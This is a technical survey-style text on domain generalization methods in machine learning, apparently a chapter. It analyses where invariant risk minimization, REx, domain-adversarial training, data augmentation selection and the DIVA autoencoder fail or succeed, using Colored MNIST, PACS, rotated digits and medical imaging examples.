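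REx and IRM fail in different circumstances. If one domain is noisier than another, even the best classifier has unequal losses, and REx can equalise them only by making predictions worse where the labels are clean. In simulations with such noise, IRM succeeded and REx did poorly. REx did better than IRM when Krueger and colleagues also varied the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour between the training domains. They tried 340 random settings for each degree of imbalance. When the imbalance was strong, no IRM run beat chance, and REx beat it in only 4.4% of runs for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades.

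### A classifier with no penalty that still uses colour

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all outputs by the same factor would lower the loss. Kamath and colleagues showed that a classifier can pass this check in every domain while depending on colour. They reduced each image to two cues, shape and colour, each pointing to the label +1 or −1. In their example, shape is wrong 10% of the time in all domains, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain. Shape is now the stronger cue in training, so the task should be easier than the original.

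Let the classifier output a when both clues point to +1, and b when the shape points to +1 and the colour to −1. For the mirror-image cases it outputs −a and −b. The loss is half the squared difference between output and label, so the slope at w = 1 is zero if the average of the squared output equals the average of output times label. If the colour is wrong with probability β, this gives

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

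Both sides are linear in β, so if they agree at 0.2 and 0.25, they agree at every value. Adding more domains of this kind therefore cannot rule out a solution. Matching the coefficients of β gives 0.8(b² − a²) = b − a, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25.

If a = b, the remaining equation gives 0.8 or zero for both. The solution at 0.8 is the intended classifier, which ignores colour, and the solution at zero is a classifier that always outputs zero. If a + b = 1.25, the equation gives a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, or the two values swapped. The classifier with a = 0.956 is much more confident when the colour agrees with the shape, yet its penalty is zero in every domain.

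| Classifier | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Loss, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (0.8 and 0.8) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Unintended (0.956 and 0.294) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The unintended solution has the lowest training loss of the solutions with zero penalty, so IRMv1 with a very large λ selects it. It does worse than ERM in the test domain. The original IRM condition, in which w can be any function, would exclude it because the average label when both clues point to +1 differs between the training domains (0.946 in the first and 0.929 in the second).

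The flaw here harms confidence but not accuracy, because all three classifiers follow the shape when the clues disagree and are therefore right 90% of the time in every environment. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the theory had predicted that IRMv1 would do worse. With the original error rates, the theory predicts that IRMv1 finds the shape-only classifier, so the original experiment could not have revealed the flaw.

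Small samples cause a separate problem. Kamath and colleagues took three domains in which the shape is wrong 25% of the time and the colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, then moved these rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. Only the classifier that always outputs zero still had a slope of exactly zero in all three domains. A mild penalty tolerates such deviations, but nobody knew a principled way to choose λ. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), one way of optimising IRMv1 on Colored MNIST ended with a training and test loss of 0.69, which is ln 2, the loss from answering fifty-fifty every time. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the invariance it was designed for.

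### Too few domains

Colored MNIST has one misleading feature and two training domains. Real photographs can have many misleading features, such as landscape, light and camera. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model with d_e misleading features. In their model, the label shifts the average of every hidden feature. This shift is the same in all domains for the causal features but varies between domains for the misleading ones. The input is a function of all the features, and each domain supplies unlimited data.

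If that function is linear, IRM finds the right classifier when there are more than d_e training domains, apart from degenerate cases. With d_e or fewer domains and linearly independent shifts, the IRM solution relies on misleading features. This happens even with the original condition, so a better penalty would not fix it.

Two misleading features can combine into one that looks reliable across two domains. Suppose that the features have averages 2y and y in the first domain, and y and 2y in the second, where y is +1 or −1 and every feature has variance 1. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has an average of 3y and the same variance in both domains, so the same classifier based on the sum is optimal in both. In a third domain with averages −y and −2y, the sum has an average of −3y, and that classifier usually predicts the wrong class.

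Such a combination can predict better than the causal feature. If the classes are balanced and the causal feature has mean y and variance 1, a classifier that uses only that feature is wrong about 16% of the time, while one that uses only the misleading sum is wrong 1.7% of the time in each training domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a general condition under which this happens.

Their result for non-linear functions is worse for IRM. They construct a classifier that uses only the causal features for inputs close to the training data and all the features elsewhere. Its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially as d_e grows, because almost no training examples lie in the second region. In a sufficiently different domain, nearly all examples lie in that second region, and the classifier behaves like one trained by ERM. If the correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the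 time. The theorem shows that this classifier would be hard to tell from the right one using training data, but not that gradient descent would find it. The proofs also apply to REx and several related methods.

### Limiting the information in the features

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, responded to these failures with a limit on how much the features may reveal about the input. They reasoned that if several sets of features all appear stable across the training domains, the smallest set is the least likely to include misleading ones. With Z = Φ(X) for the features and D for the domain, their objective is to maximise

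I(Z; Y) − λ I(Y; D | Z) − β I(X; Z).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards features that predict the label. The second expresses the IRM condition that, once Z is known, the domain should give no further information about the label. The third penalises any information Z carries about the input.

Nobody can calculate these quantities directly for images, so Li and colleagues approximated them with neural networks. For the third term, they used the penalty that keeps a VAE's encoder close to its prior. They left out the decoder because the features only have to predict the label.

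For the second term they trained two classifiers on the same features, only one of which also received the domain number. The penalty is the loss of the classifier without the domain number minus the loss of the one with it. In Colored MNIST, two classifiers that used colour alone would have average losses of 0.423 and 0.413, giving a penalty of 0.01. For shape the penalty is zero. This method avoids the restriction to a linear w that Kamath and colleagues exploited. But the penalty on colour is small compared with colour's 0.14 advantage over shape in average loss, so λ must be at least about 14 for the objective to favour shape.

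The main experiment used a ten-class version of the coloured digits. Each digit has its own colour, which is always present in one training domain and present with probability 0.9 in the other. In the test domain the colours are random.

| Method | Ten-class coloured digits, test | Photographs with coloured lines, test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.2% | 65.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| IRM with an information limit | 71.8% | 65.8% |
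| Invariant Information Bottleneck | 74.2% | 71.0% |

Ahuja and colleagues developed the method in the third row at the same time. It adds an information limit to ordinary IRM and accounts for most of the gain on the digits. The digit score in the last row varied between runs (±4.8 points), so its lead over the third row is uncertain. The photographs come from ten classes, and half the training images in each class carried a pattern of lines specific to that class. The test images had no lines.

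Li and colleagues also removed one penalty at a time. The digit score fell to 69.52% without the domain penalty and to 66.93% without the information penalty. Their results for the photographs include the same two scores with the same margins of error. Two different datasets are very unlikely to produce such a match, so at least one pair is probably a copying error, and the separate contribution of each penalty remains unclear.

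On the two-class Colored MNIST, with one training domain held out to choose the settings, the new method scored 39.9% and IRM scored 40.3%. The new method did better on photographs. Its average over seven datasets was 64.9%, compared with 63.2% for ERM and 64.0% for the best other method.

The argument for the information limit rests on the assumptions that the causal feature is compact and that it is the best single predictor. The example with the misleading sum violates the second assumption. The first is doubtful for coloured digits, since recording one of two colours takes much less information than describing a shape. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that spurious patterns are often simpler to detect than real ones. In such cases, only the domain penalty can discourage the use of colour, and the information penalty encourages it.

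### When the training domains are informative enough

Later theoretical work has mostly examined which training domains allow IRM to work. At minimum, the misleading correlation must vary between them. If colour were right 85% of the time in both domains of Colored MNIST, IRM would treat it as stable and favour it over shape. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, meets this requirement by building training domains in which the shortcuts have different strengths. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the choice of domains as the central scientific question, and regards IRM as useful in simple linear settings but only one influence among many in large networks.

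Two domains may still differ too little to identify the correct set of variables. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives two-variable examples in which two sets of variables are both stable across the first two domains, and a third domain rules out one of the sets. The correct set is the smaller one in one example and the larger one in another, so always choosing the smaller set would sometimes be wrong.

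Kamath and colleagues prove a more positive result for problems with finitely many possible inputs. If the domains depend on a parameter through a sufficiently regular (analytic) function, almost any two of them are enough to determine which classifiers satisfy the original IRM condition in all domains. The misleading sum above required features that can take any value, but a finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways. IRM may still choose badly among the remaining classifiers. In another of their examples, two classifiers are both stable, but the one with lower training loss has higher loss in some of the other domains.

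Real data are also limited in quantity. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls IRM doubly underspecified, because training includes only some of the possible domains and a finite number of examples from each. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* proves that a finite sample can be enough to recover the right set of variables if a margin condition holds (in such results, a minimum gap between right and wrong answers). The guarantee applies to selecting measured variables, not to learning features from pixels. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports that IRM's performance in practice depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is. It cites a study of language tasks in which IRM improved little on ERM.

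A classifier can also discard some causal features because the others are enough to do well in the training domains, a problem *DivIL* (2025) calls over-invariance. For example, a classifier that recognises cows only by their horns would satisfy the IRM condition if horns were equally informative in every training domain, but it would fail in a country where farmers remove the horns.

The hospital example does not meet the IRM condition because, as with the blurred cow or camel, the best prediction changes with the class frequencies. If pneumonia makes a certain shadow on the lung ten times as likely, then with the prevalences that Zech and colleagues recorded, the probability of pneumonia given this shadow would be 84% at Mount Sinai and 11% at NIH. IRM would penalise a classifier for relying on this causal factor, just as it does for relying on the colour of a digit.

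## Data augmentation as a simulated intervention

The obvious way to stop a classifier from recognising the hospital is to remove all trace of it from the features. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a well-known method for doing this, usually called DANN. It jointly trains one network to compute features from the image, a second to predict the label from those features, and a third, the domain classifier, to predict the domain from the same features. A gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, which trains the feature network to make the domain harder to recognise. If training succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in every domain and the domain classifier can only guess.

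### The price of hiding the domain

Features with the same distribution in every domain produce predictions with the same distribution in every domain. That is the situation of the classifier that had to answer "cow" equally often in two countries. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general result in a study of fairness, with groups of people in place of domains. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates in two domains and p₁ and p₂ the frequencies of one of two classes, then

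ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so their average is at least 40%. This matches the 40% average found for that classifier.

Pneumonia appears in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. If the hospital were perfectly hidden from a program, its error rates on the two sets would add up to at least 33 percentage points. Calling every patient healthy would give a total of 35.4 points, so the program could improve on that by at most 2.4 points.

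The average error over all images may not reveal the problem, because the bound does not depend on the sizes of the domains. Suppose 95% of the animal photographs come from the first country. A classifier could label all of those correctly and misclassify 80% of the photographs from the second country, yet have an overall error of 4%.

Real features always keep some trace of the domain, so a practical bound has to allow for imperfect matching. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it, one averages the two distributions, takes the KL divergence of each from the average, and averages the two results. With logarithms to base 2, it lies between 0 and 1. The bound uses its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance d, because the square root obeys the triangle inequality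 and the divergence itself does not. Going from the labels of one domain to those of the other by way of the predictions gives

d(labels) ≤ d(features) + √ε₁ + √ε₂,

where d(labels) and d(features) are the distances between the two domains' label distributions and feature distributions. The inequality uses two facts: a classifier cannot make two domains more different than their features are, and the distance between true and predicted labels within a domain is at most the square root of the error rate. It follows that

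ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(features))²

whenever the labels differ at least as much as the features. For frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, d(labels) is 0.73, so perfectly matched features give a combined error of at least 0.27. This is much weaker than 0.8, and if the features keep a distance of 0.3, the bound drops to 0.09. But it shows that, in such cases, closer matching raises the minimum error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates the bound and concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ.

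Equal class frequencies do not make matching safe either. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the inputs of one domain are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. The inputs of the other domain are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. Half of each domain is in class 1, and the rule "class 1 between −½ and 1½" is always right. Adding 1 to the inputs of the first domain and subtracting 1 from those of the second moves both onto the interval from 0 to 1. The features then match perfectly, but class 1 occupies the upper half in one domain and the lower half in the other, so any classifier's error rates on the two domains add up to 1. Training with labels from both domains would rule out such features, but an unseen domain has no labels to reveal the mix-up.

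In another experiment, DANN was trained to transfer between three collections of digits whose class frequencies differ. Accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the training collection kept rising. The decline fits the theory, although long training can harm a network for other reasons too.

### An error in the bound for many domains

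Ilse and colleagues extend the bound to N training domains and one test domain by adding up the two-domain inequality over all pairs. Their version for perfectly matched features is

Σ d(labels of i, labels of j) ≤ 2 Σ √ε_k,

with the left-hand sum over all pairs of domains and the right-hand sum over all N + 1 domains. The factor 2 is a mistake. Each domain belongs to N pairs, so its error term appears N times and the factor should be N.

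The printed inequality fails with four domains if three contain only cows, one contains only camels, and the classifier always answers "cow". Three pairs of domains have a label distance of 1, so the left side is 3. Only the camel domain has errors, with an error rate of 1, so the printed right side is 2. With the factor N = 3, both sides equal 3. The paper also writes the symbol for the divergence where the proof needs its square root. The corrected bound still implies that perfectly matched features must cause errors when class frequencies differ, but with more than three domains it is weaker than the printed bound.

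### Matching within each class

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, train features to have the same distribution in every domain within each class. Cows from one country then only have to resemble cows from the other, which removes the conflict with class frequencies. Later papers call the method CDANN. It is based on the idea that in images the class usually causes the features, so the best prediction for a given image can change between domains.

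The method has a separate domain classifier for each class, trained only on images of that class. These classifiers may overfit when a class has few images, so Li and colleagues add another domain classifier that receives all images, weighted so that every class counts equally within each domain. For a country with 90 cow images and 10 camel images, each cow image has a weight of 0.56 and each camel image a weight of 5, so each class has a total weight of about 50. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) notes that, including the label classifier, the method has two more classifiers than there are classes. The paper lists as an advantage over DANN that the causal features need not be equally common in all domains.

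The method cannot predict the class frequencies of a new domain. Its guarantee that features and labels will match there holds only if the classes are balanced. Otherwise, the features must be clear enough to determine the label by themselves, and a blurred outline or an ambiguous shadow on a lung is not.

Matching within classes also fails if the members of a class differ between domains. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) gives an example in which the label is 1 if a hidden causal feature c is at least 0. The classifier's inputs are c + α and α, where α is a domain-dependent shift equal to 1 and 2 in the two training domains and 0 in the test domain.

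| Domain | Shift α | c in class 1 | c + α in class 1 | c in class 0 | c + α in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 | −2 to 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Second training domain | 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | −3 to −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Test domain | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, c + α has the same distribution in both training domains, and a threshold of 1.5 separates the classes perfectly. In the test domain, that threshold correctly classifies only a quarter of class 1, and accuracy drops to 62.5%. Subtracting α recovers c, which predicts the class correctly in every domain but violates the matching condition.

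Mahajan and colleagues propose that two inputs should have the same features if they show the same object, such as one person photographed from two angles or one image in two colours. They tested this on artificial data with a simple misleading feature and a more complicated stable one. CDANN scored 55.9% in the test domain and ERM 57.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Matching inputs that had the same value of the stable feature raised the score to 77.8%. That value is unknown for real photographs, but changing a photograph's colours produces a second image of the same object.

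### Editing the image instead of the scene

Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images, with their labels unchanged. Ilse and colleagues explain its effect with their graph of country, landscape and animal. The image is x = f(h_d, h_y), where h_d stands for the visible features that come from the landscape d, and h_y for those that come from the animal y.

An intervention on the landscape, do(d), would mean taking cows to the desert. It cuts the arrow from country to landscape, so landscape and animal become independent. An intervention on the visible features, do(h_d), would mean, for example, spreading sand over a pasture. It cuts the arrow from the landscape to its visible features. Cows would still live mostly in pastures, but the colour of the ground would no longer help to identify them. Both interventions require taking new photographs.

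Editing old photographs is an adequate substitute if it leads to the same images as changing the scene:

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y).

The left side of the equation represents taking the picture and then editing it, while the right side represents changing the scene before taking the picture. Ilse and colleagues call the equality of the two sides intervention-augmentation equivariance. Rotating a picture of a handwritten digit satisfies this condition, since the result looks like a digit written at another angle. Shifting the hue of an entire photograph of a cow on grass may not satisfy it, because the shift recolours the cow as well as the grass. If coat colour helps to identify the animal, the edit also changes h_y.

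The edits are random, which corresponds to setting h_d to a random value. Setting h_d to a fixed value, for instance by giving all tissue images the same stain colour, would require first estimating its current value in every image. The paper cites a comparison on tissue from nine laboratories in which random colour changes worked better than standardising the colours.

Nobody can verify the condition for real images, so an experiment with artificial data simulated violations of it. The domain caused five features and the label caused another five, and the two groups were correlated in training but not at test time. The augmentation added random noise between −10 and 10 to some of the features, and a linear regression then predicted the sum of the label's five components. When only the five domain features received noise, the regression did as well as one that used only the label's features.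 Adding noise to the label's features increased the error, but it remained below that of ERM on unaltered data when at least three of the domain features also received noise. An imperfect augmentation can therefore still help, at least in a linear model with a strong confounder.

### Choosing the augmentation by domain accuracy

Select Data Augmentation (SDA), a three-step selection algorithm, starts from a list of ten alterations: brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, and vertical and horizontal flips.

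1. Divide the images from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each alteration, train a network to recognise the domain from altered training images, and record its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Choose the alteration with the lowest accuracy, averaged over five runs, along with any others within its standard error.

A low domain accuracy is supposed to mean that the alteration has weakened the arrow from the domain to its visible features. However, when class and domain are correlated, the class also helps predict the domain. In the example with two countries, someone who recognises the animal can name the country with 90% accuracy without seeing any landscape. An alteration that removed the landscape perfectly would leave the domain accuracy at 90%, while one that also made the animals unrecognisable would lower it to 50%, so SDA would choose the second.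 SDA does not check whether the label is still visible and relies on the user to exclude destructive alterations. The ranges used in the paper were chosen so that no alteration would wipe out an image.

The SDA experiments used three image datasets. The first consists of digits rotated by 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees. Each angle is a domain with 80 to 160 training images per digit. The second is Colored MNIST. The third, PACS, contains 9,991 images of seven classes, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. For the rotated digits and PACS, each domain served once as the test domain, and the table gives the average.

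| Dataset | ERM | CDANN | ERM with all ten alterations | ERM with SDA's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 88.3% | 70.5% | 95.9% |
| Colored MNIST, test domain | 17.1% | not tested | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 68.9% | 58.8% | 74.9% |

Using all ten alterations at once was worse than using none on two of the three datasets. Random rotation alone caused a drastic drop on PACS, presumably because dogs and houses are usually upright. The common advice to use any alteration that preserves the label is therefore not enough, because an alteration such as rotation can preserve the label and still destroy a feature that helps to recognise it.

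SDA chose rotation for the rotated digits. ERM's accuracy was 75.4% on upright digits and 79.6% on digits turned by 90 degrees, the two angles at the ends of the range. Random rotation raised both to about 96%. But rotations between 0 and 359 degrees include the test angle, so the test domain was no longer new to the network. Class frequencies also vary by at most a factor of two between angles, so the experiment mainly tests performance on unfamiliar angles and only slightly tests reliance on spurious correlation.

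The scores for ERM, DANN and CDANN on the rotated digits match, to the last printed digit, those that Li and colleagues published two years earlier, so they were probably copied from there. On PACS, the CDANN scores also match, but the ERM scores do not. This makes CDANN look 9 points worse than ERM on photographs (78.7% against 87.7%), although in the original experiment it was slightly better than the ERM baseline (78.65% against 77.98%).

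On Colored MNIST, SDA selected hue and translation augmentations and reached 74.1% accuracy. This is close to the 75% that is possible from shape alone, and about the same as the 73.0% that Arjovsky and colleagues obtained with greyscale images. SDA used only the training domains, whereas IRM and REx scored lower even with settings tuned on the test domain. However, SDA's list of possible augmentations included hue, which hints that colour might be irrelevant, and IRM and REx received no such hint.

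On PACS, SDA chose brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Its average of 74.9% was the highest of the ten methods, 1.5 points above the runner-up, JigSaw. The lead comes from the sketches, where SDA scored 72.2% and the next best method scored 65.2%. Averaged over the other three styles, SDA scored 75.8%, behind MetaReg at 77.1% and JigSaw at 76.1%. Sketches are black lines on white paper, so a network trained to ignore colour has an advantage there whether or not colour was correlated with the class.

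### Did the domain become harder to recognise?

If SDA works for the reason Ilse and colleagues give, the alterations it chooses should make the domain much harder to recognise. Their appendix reports domain accuracies that can be used to check this, all from networks trained with one alteration at a time.

| Alteration | Rotated digits | Colored MNIST | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 98.95% | 50.1894% | 96.03% (chosen) |
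| Hue | 98.66% | 50.0006% (chosen) | 96.32% (chosen) |
| Rotation | 64.70% (chosen) | 50.0024% | 96.59% |
| Translation | 90.84% | 50.0004% (chosen) | 96.82% |
| Horizontal flip | 91.98% | 50.4060% | 96.54% |

The rotated digits support the explanation. Rotation lowers domain accuracy far more than any other alteration, and wider rotations lower it further. With training angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees, domain accuracy was 92.6% after random rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and 51.7% after rotations over the full circle. Differences in class frequencies alone would allow only about 39%, so some trace of the original angle probably remained.

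Colored MNIST does not support it. Half the digits are red in both training domains, so colour alone contains no information about the domain. The only clue is that colour and shape agree slightly more often in one domain (70% of images) than in the other (65%), so the best possible domain classifier would be right 52.5% of the time. None of the networks reached that accuracy. An alteration that hid the shape would remove the clue just as well as one that hid the colour, so low domain accuracy cannot show which of the two is spurious. SDA accepted hue and rejected rotation because of a difference of 0.0018 percentage points. Even if all 60,000 MNIST training images had been in the validation set, this would be about one image per run. Random hue clearly works on this dataset, but SDA seems to have chosen it by luck.

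On PACS, the domain could still be predicted with about 96% accuracy after each of the chosen alterations. Each one therefore left the arrow from style to visible features almost intact, as expected, since a cartoon in odd colours is still recognisably a cartoon. The paper does not report domain accuracy for the four alterations combined, which might be lower. Saturation had the lowest domain accuracy, with a standard error of 0.43 points, so the cutoff for selection was 96.46%. Rotation, which is harmful on this dataset, missed the cutoff by only 0.13 points.

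Accuracy on PACS did improve, but these figures give little reason to attribute the gain to a simulated intervention on the style as a whole. The network may just have relied less on colour, which would be enough to help with sketches even if outlines and brushstrokes still revealed the style.

### Learning the alteration from data

SDA can choose only from alterations someone has thought of, and no simple formula turns one laboratory's stain into another's. In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) instead train MUNIT, an image-translation network, to produce the changes. MUNIT represents an image with one code for its content and another for its domain. DIVA, a variational autoencoder, also uses separate codes for domain and class. Combining the content of an image x with a random domain code e yields a new image G(x, e), such as the same tissue in a different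 stain.

The classifier f should then make the same prediction for both images. Since exact equality is hard to enforce, the method allows an average difference of up to a small margin γ. It minimises

loss + λ · difference,

where the difference is the average distance between the predictions for an image and for its generated version. After each step, it replaces λ by λ + η(difference − γ), or by zero if that is negative, with η as a fixed step size. The penalty therefore becomes heavier while the predictions differ by more than γ and lighter once they don't. Users of IRM have to guess the weight of the penalty. Here they choose the margin, and training finds the weight.

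Robey and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this procedure comes close to the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over all domains, including unseen ones. The remaining gap depends on the margin, the flexibility of the network and the number of examples. But the proof requires the true transformation G for every domain, and MUNIT can only approximate it from the training domains. The proof also assumes that the domain affects only the appearance of the image and that the labels have the same distribution in every domain. These assumptions rule out any correlation between label and domain. They also rule out Colored MNIST, where the label influences the colour, as Robey and colleagues concede in a footnote. They report gains of up to 30 percentage points over earlier methods on a group of benchmarks that includes Colored MNIST, PACS and the lymph-node images of Camelyon,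 but their theory does not explain a gain on Colored MNIST.

Learned alterations are especially risky when class frequencies differ between domains, because a translation network learns to make images from one domain resemble those from another. Suppose cows appear in 90% of one country's pictures and 10% of the other's, and the rest show camels. A network that matched the second country's distribution of pictures exactly would have to turn cows into camels in at least 80% of the first country's pictures. The separate code for content makes such changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. With X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network could add or remove signs of pneumonia, and the classifier would then learn to give the same answer for a sick patient and a healthy one. Scanning the same slide on two machines avoids this risk.

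## DIVA: separate hidden codes for domain and class

A classifier can also work directly from separate codes like those of MUNIT and ignore the domain code. *DIVA* (Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a classifier, the Domain Invariant Variational Autoencoder. DIVA stores domain information in its own code so that the class code need not contain it, whereas DANN tries to erase that information from the features.

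### Three codes and one decoder

Where a plain VAE has a single list of hidden numbers, DIVA has three: z_d for the domain, z_y for the class, and z_x for everything else, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. Its model of the data is

p(d, y, x, z_d, z_y, z_x) = p(d) p(y) p(z_d|d) p(z_y|y) p(z_x) p(x|z_d, z_y, z_x).

The prior for z_x is a standard Gaussian. The priors for z_d and z_y are Gaussians whose means and spreads depend on the domain and the class, respectively, and small networks learn them during training. Three encoders each compute one code from the image, and one decoder rebuilds the image from all three codes. The encoders share no parameters, because sharing them lowered accuracy on new domains.

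For a labelled image, the lower bound is

L = E[log p(x|z_d, z_x, z_y)] − β KL(q(z_d|x) ‖ p(z_d|d)) − β KL(q(z_x|x) ‖ p(z_x)) − β KL(q(z_y|x) ‖ p(z_y|y)),

and training maximises

L + α_d E[log q(d|z_d)] + α_y E[log q(y|z_y)].

The first term of L rewards reconstruction, so the three codes together must describe the whole image, including its domain. The KL terms pull each code towards its prior. All cows have the same prior for z_y, whatever country they come from, so the KL term for z_y would penalize a class code that varied with the landscape. If encoder and prior both have a standard deviation of 1, the penalty for each number in the code is half the squared distance between the two means. The factor β sets the weight of these penalties.

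The last two terms come from auxiliary classifiers, one predicting the domain from z_d and the other the class from z_y. Both terms have very large weights. For handwritten digits, Ilse and colleagues set α_d to 2,000 and α_y to 3,500, while raising β from 0 to 1 early in training.

At test time, DIVA uses only the encoder for z_y and the class classifier. The encoder computes the mean of z_y, and the classifier predicts the class from it. This takes about as much computation as running an ordinary classifier and does not require the new image's domain label. The decoder and the other two encoders affect predictions only through their influence on training.

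### Images without a class label

Hospitals usually know which machine produced an image even if nobody has recorded a diagnosis. DIVA can learn from such images by using its class classifier's predicted probabilities in place of the missing label. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.7 for "infected" and 0.3 for "healthy", DIVA computes the KL penalty for z_y once for each class and averages the two values with these weights. The bound also gains the term −KL(q(y|z_y) ‖ p(y)), which penalises predictions that depart from the overall class frequencies. The reconstruction term and the terms for z_d and z_x stay the same.

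### Rotated digits and blood cells

For their main benchmark, Ilse and colleagues took 100 MNIST images of each digit and rotated them by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. Each angle is a domain. They trained on five angles and tested on the sixth.

| Test angle | DANN | HEX | VAE with a single code | DIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 86.7% | 90.1% | 88.4% | 93.5% |
| 15° to 60°, average | 97.5% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
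| 75° | 89.1% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| All six, average | 94.3% | 95.8% | 93.9% | 97.2% |

HEX, which tries to remove superficial statistics from the features, has the best published average among the rival methods, at 95.8%. The paper prints 95.2% for a variant called ADV, but its six scores also average 95.8%, which ties it with HEX. Most of DIVA's lead comes from the two ends of the range, where the network has to extrapolate.

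The experiment cannot show that DIVA breaks a spurious correlation, because every angle has the same number of images of each digit, so the angle does not help predict the digit. The test images are also rotated copies of the training images, so the task tests recognition of a familiar digit at a new angle. The paper gives no score for ERM on this task. The single-code VAE cannot stand in for ERM, because both auxiliary classifiers use its one code, which forces that code to encode the angle as well as the digit.

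Unlabelled images helped most when they came from an angle close to the test angle. With 75 degrees as the test domain, removing all 60-degree images from training lowered DIVA's accuracy to 73.8%. Adding them back without their class labels raised it to 80.6%, compared with 93.0% when the labels were included.

The other experiment was to detect malaria parasites in photographs of single red blood cells from a hospital in Chittagong, Bangladesh. A dye turns the parasites pink and gives the rest of the cell a colour that varies by patient, so each patient is a domain. Ilse and colleagues trained on nine patients and tested on a tenth, with 5,922 cells in all. The average AUC was 0.952 for an ordinary classifier, 0.954 for DANN and 0.958 for DIVA.

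DIVA did better than the ordinary classifier for eight of the ten patients, but about half of its total gain came from one patient (0.906 to 0.933) whose cells were stained pink like the parasites. It did slightly worse for another patient with pink cells (0.828 to 0.821). Ilse and colleagues note that the average gain is within the standard error of 0.016. But that error mostly reflects that some patients are harder than others for every method, so it is a poor test of whether the gain is real.

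DIVA's AUC on the first pink patient fell from 0.933 to 0.719 when training excluded the second. Adding the second patient's cells back without labels raised it to 0.794, recovering about a third of the loss. DANN improved less, from 0.692 to 0.721. DANN can use unlabelled cells only to make the features harder to assign to a patient, whereas DIVA also uses them to train the class code and the decoder.

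Class and domain labels are only weakly correlated in this test too. Ilse and colleagues chose these ten patients partly because infected cells were about equally common in all of them. They call this condition necessary for domain generalization, citing Zhao and colleagues.

To check that the codes were separate, the DIVA paper trained small networks to predict infection from one code at a time. Networks given only z_d or z_x did no better than always guessing the more common class. The paper does not report whether the patient can be predicted from z_y, although that is the test of domain invariance. For the digits, a plot of a two-dimensional version of z_y showed no grouping by angle.

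In their later paper on data augmentation, Ilse and colleagues list DIVA among the methods that "do not explicitly address the problem of hidden confounders", though they say some of these methods may do so implicitly. In that paper's version of the rotated digits, the class frequencies do vary between angles, but the paper reports no results for DIVA.

### Why a VAE needs labels

Researchers call a representation disentangled if each factor behind the images, such as shape or colour, changes only its own part of the code. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that images alone cannot guarantee disentanglement. This was already known for a Gaussian prior, which stays the same when the hidden numbers are rotated. Their theorem covers every continuous prior in which the hidden numbers are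 independent, including those that rotation would change, such as a uniform distribution over a square.

One can build the required transformation in three steps:

1. Convert each hidden number to a Gaussian one by matching percentiles, so that the median becomes 0 and so on.
2. Rotate the resulting list so that every new number depends on all the old ones.
3. Convert each number back to its original distribution, again by percentiles.

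The new numbers have the same joint distribution as the old ones. A decoder that first undoes the three steps produces the same images with the same probabilities. No method that uses only the images can distinguish the two models, so its code must mix the numbers of at least one model.

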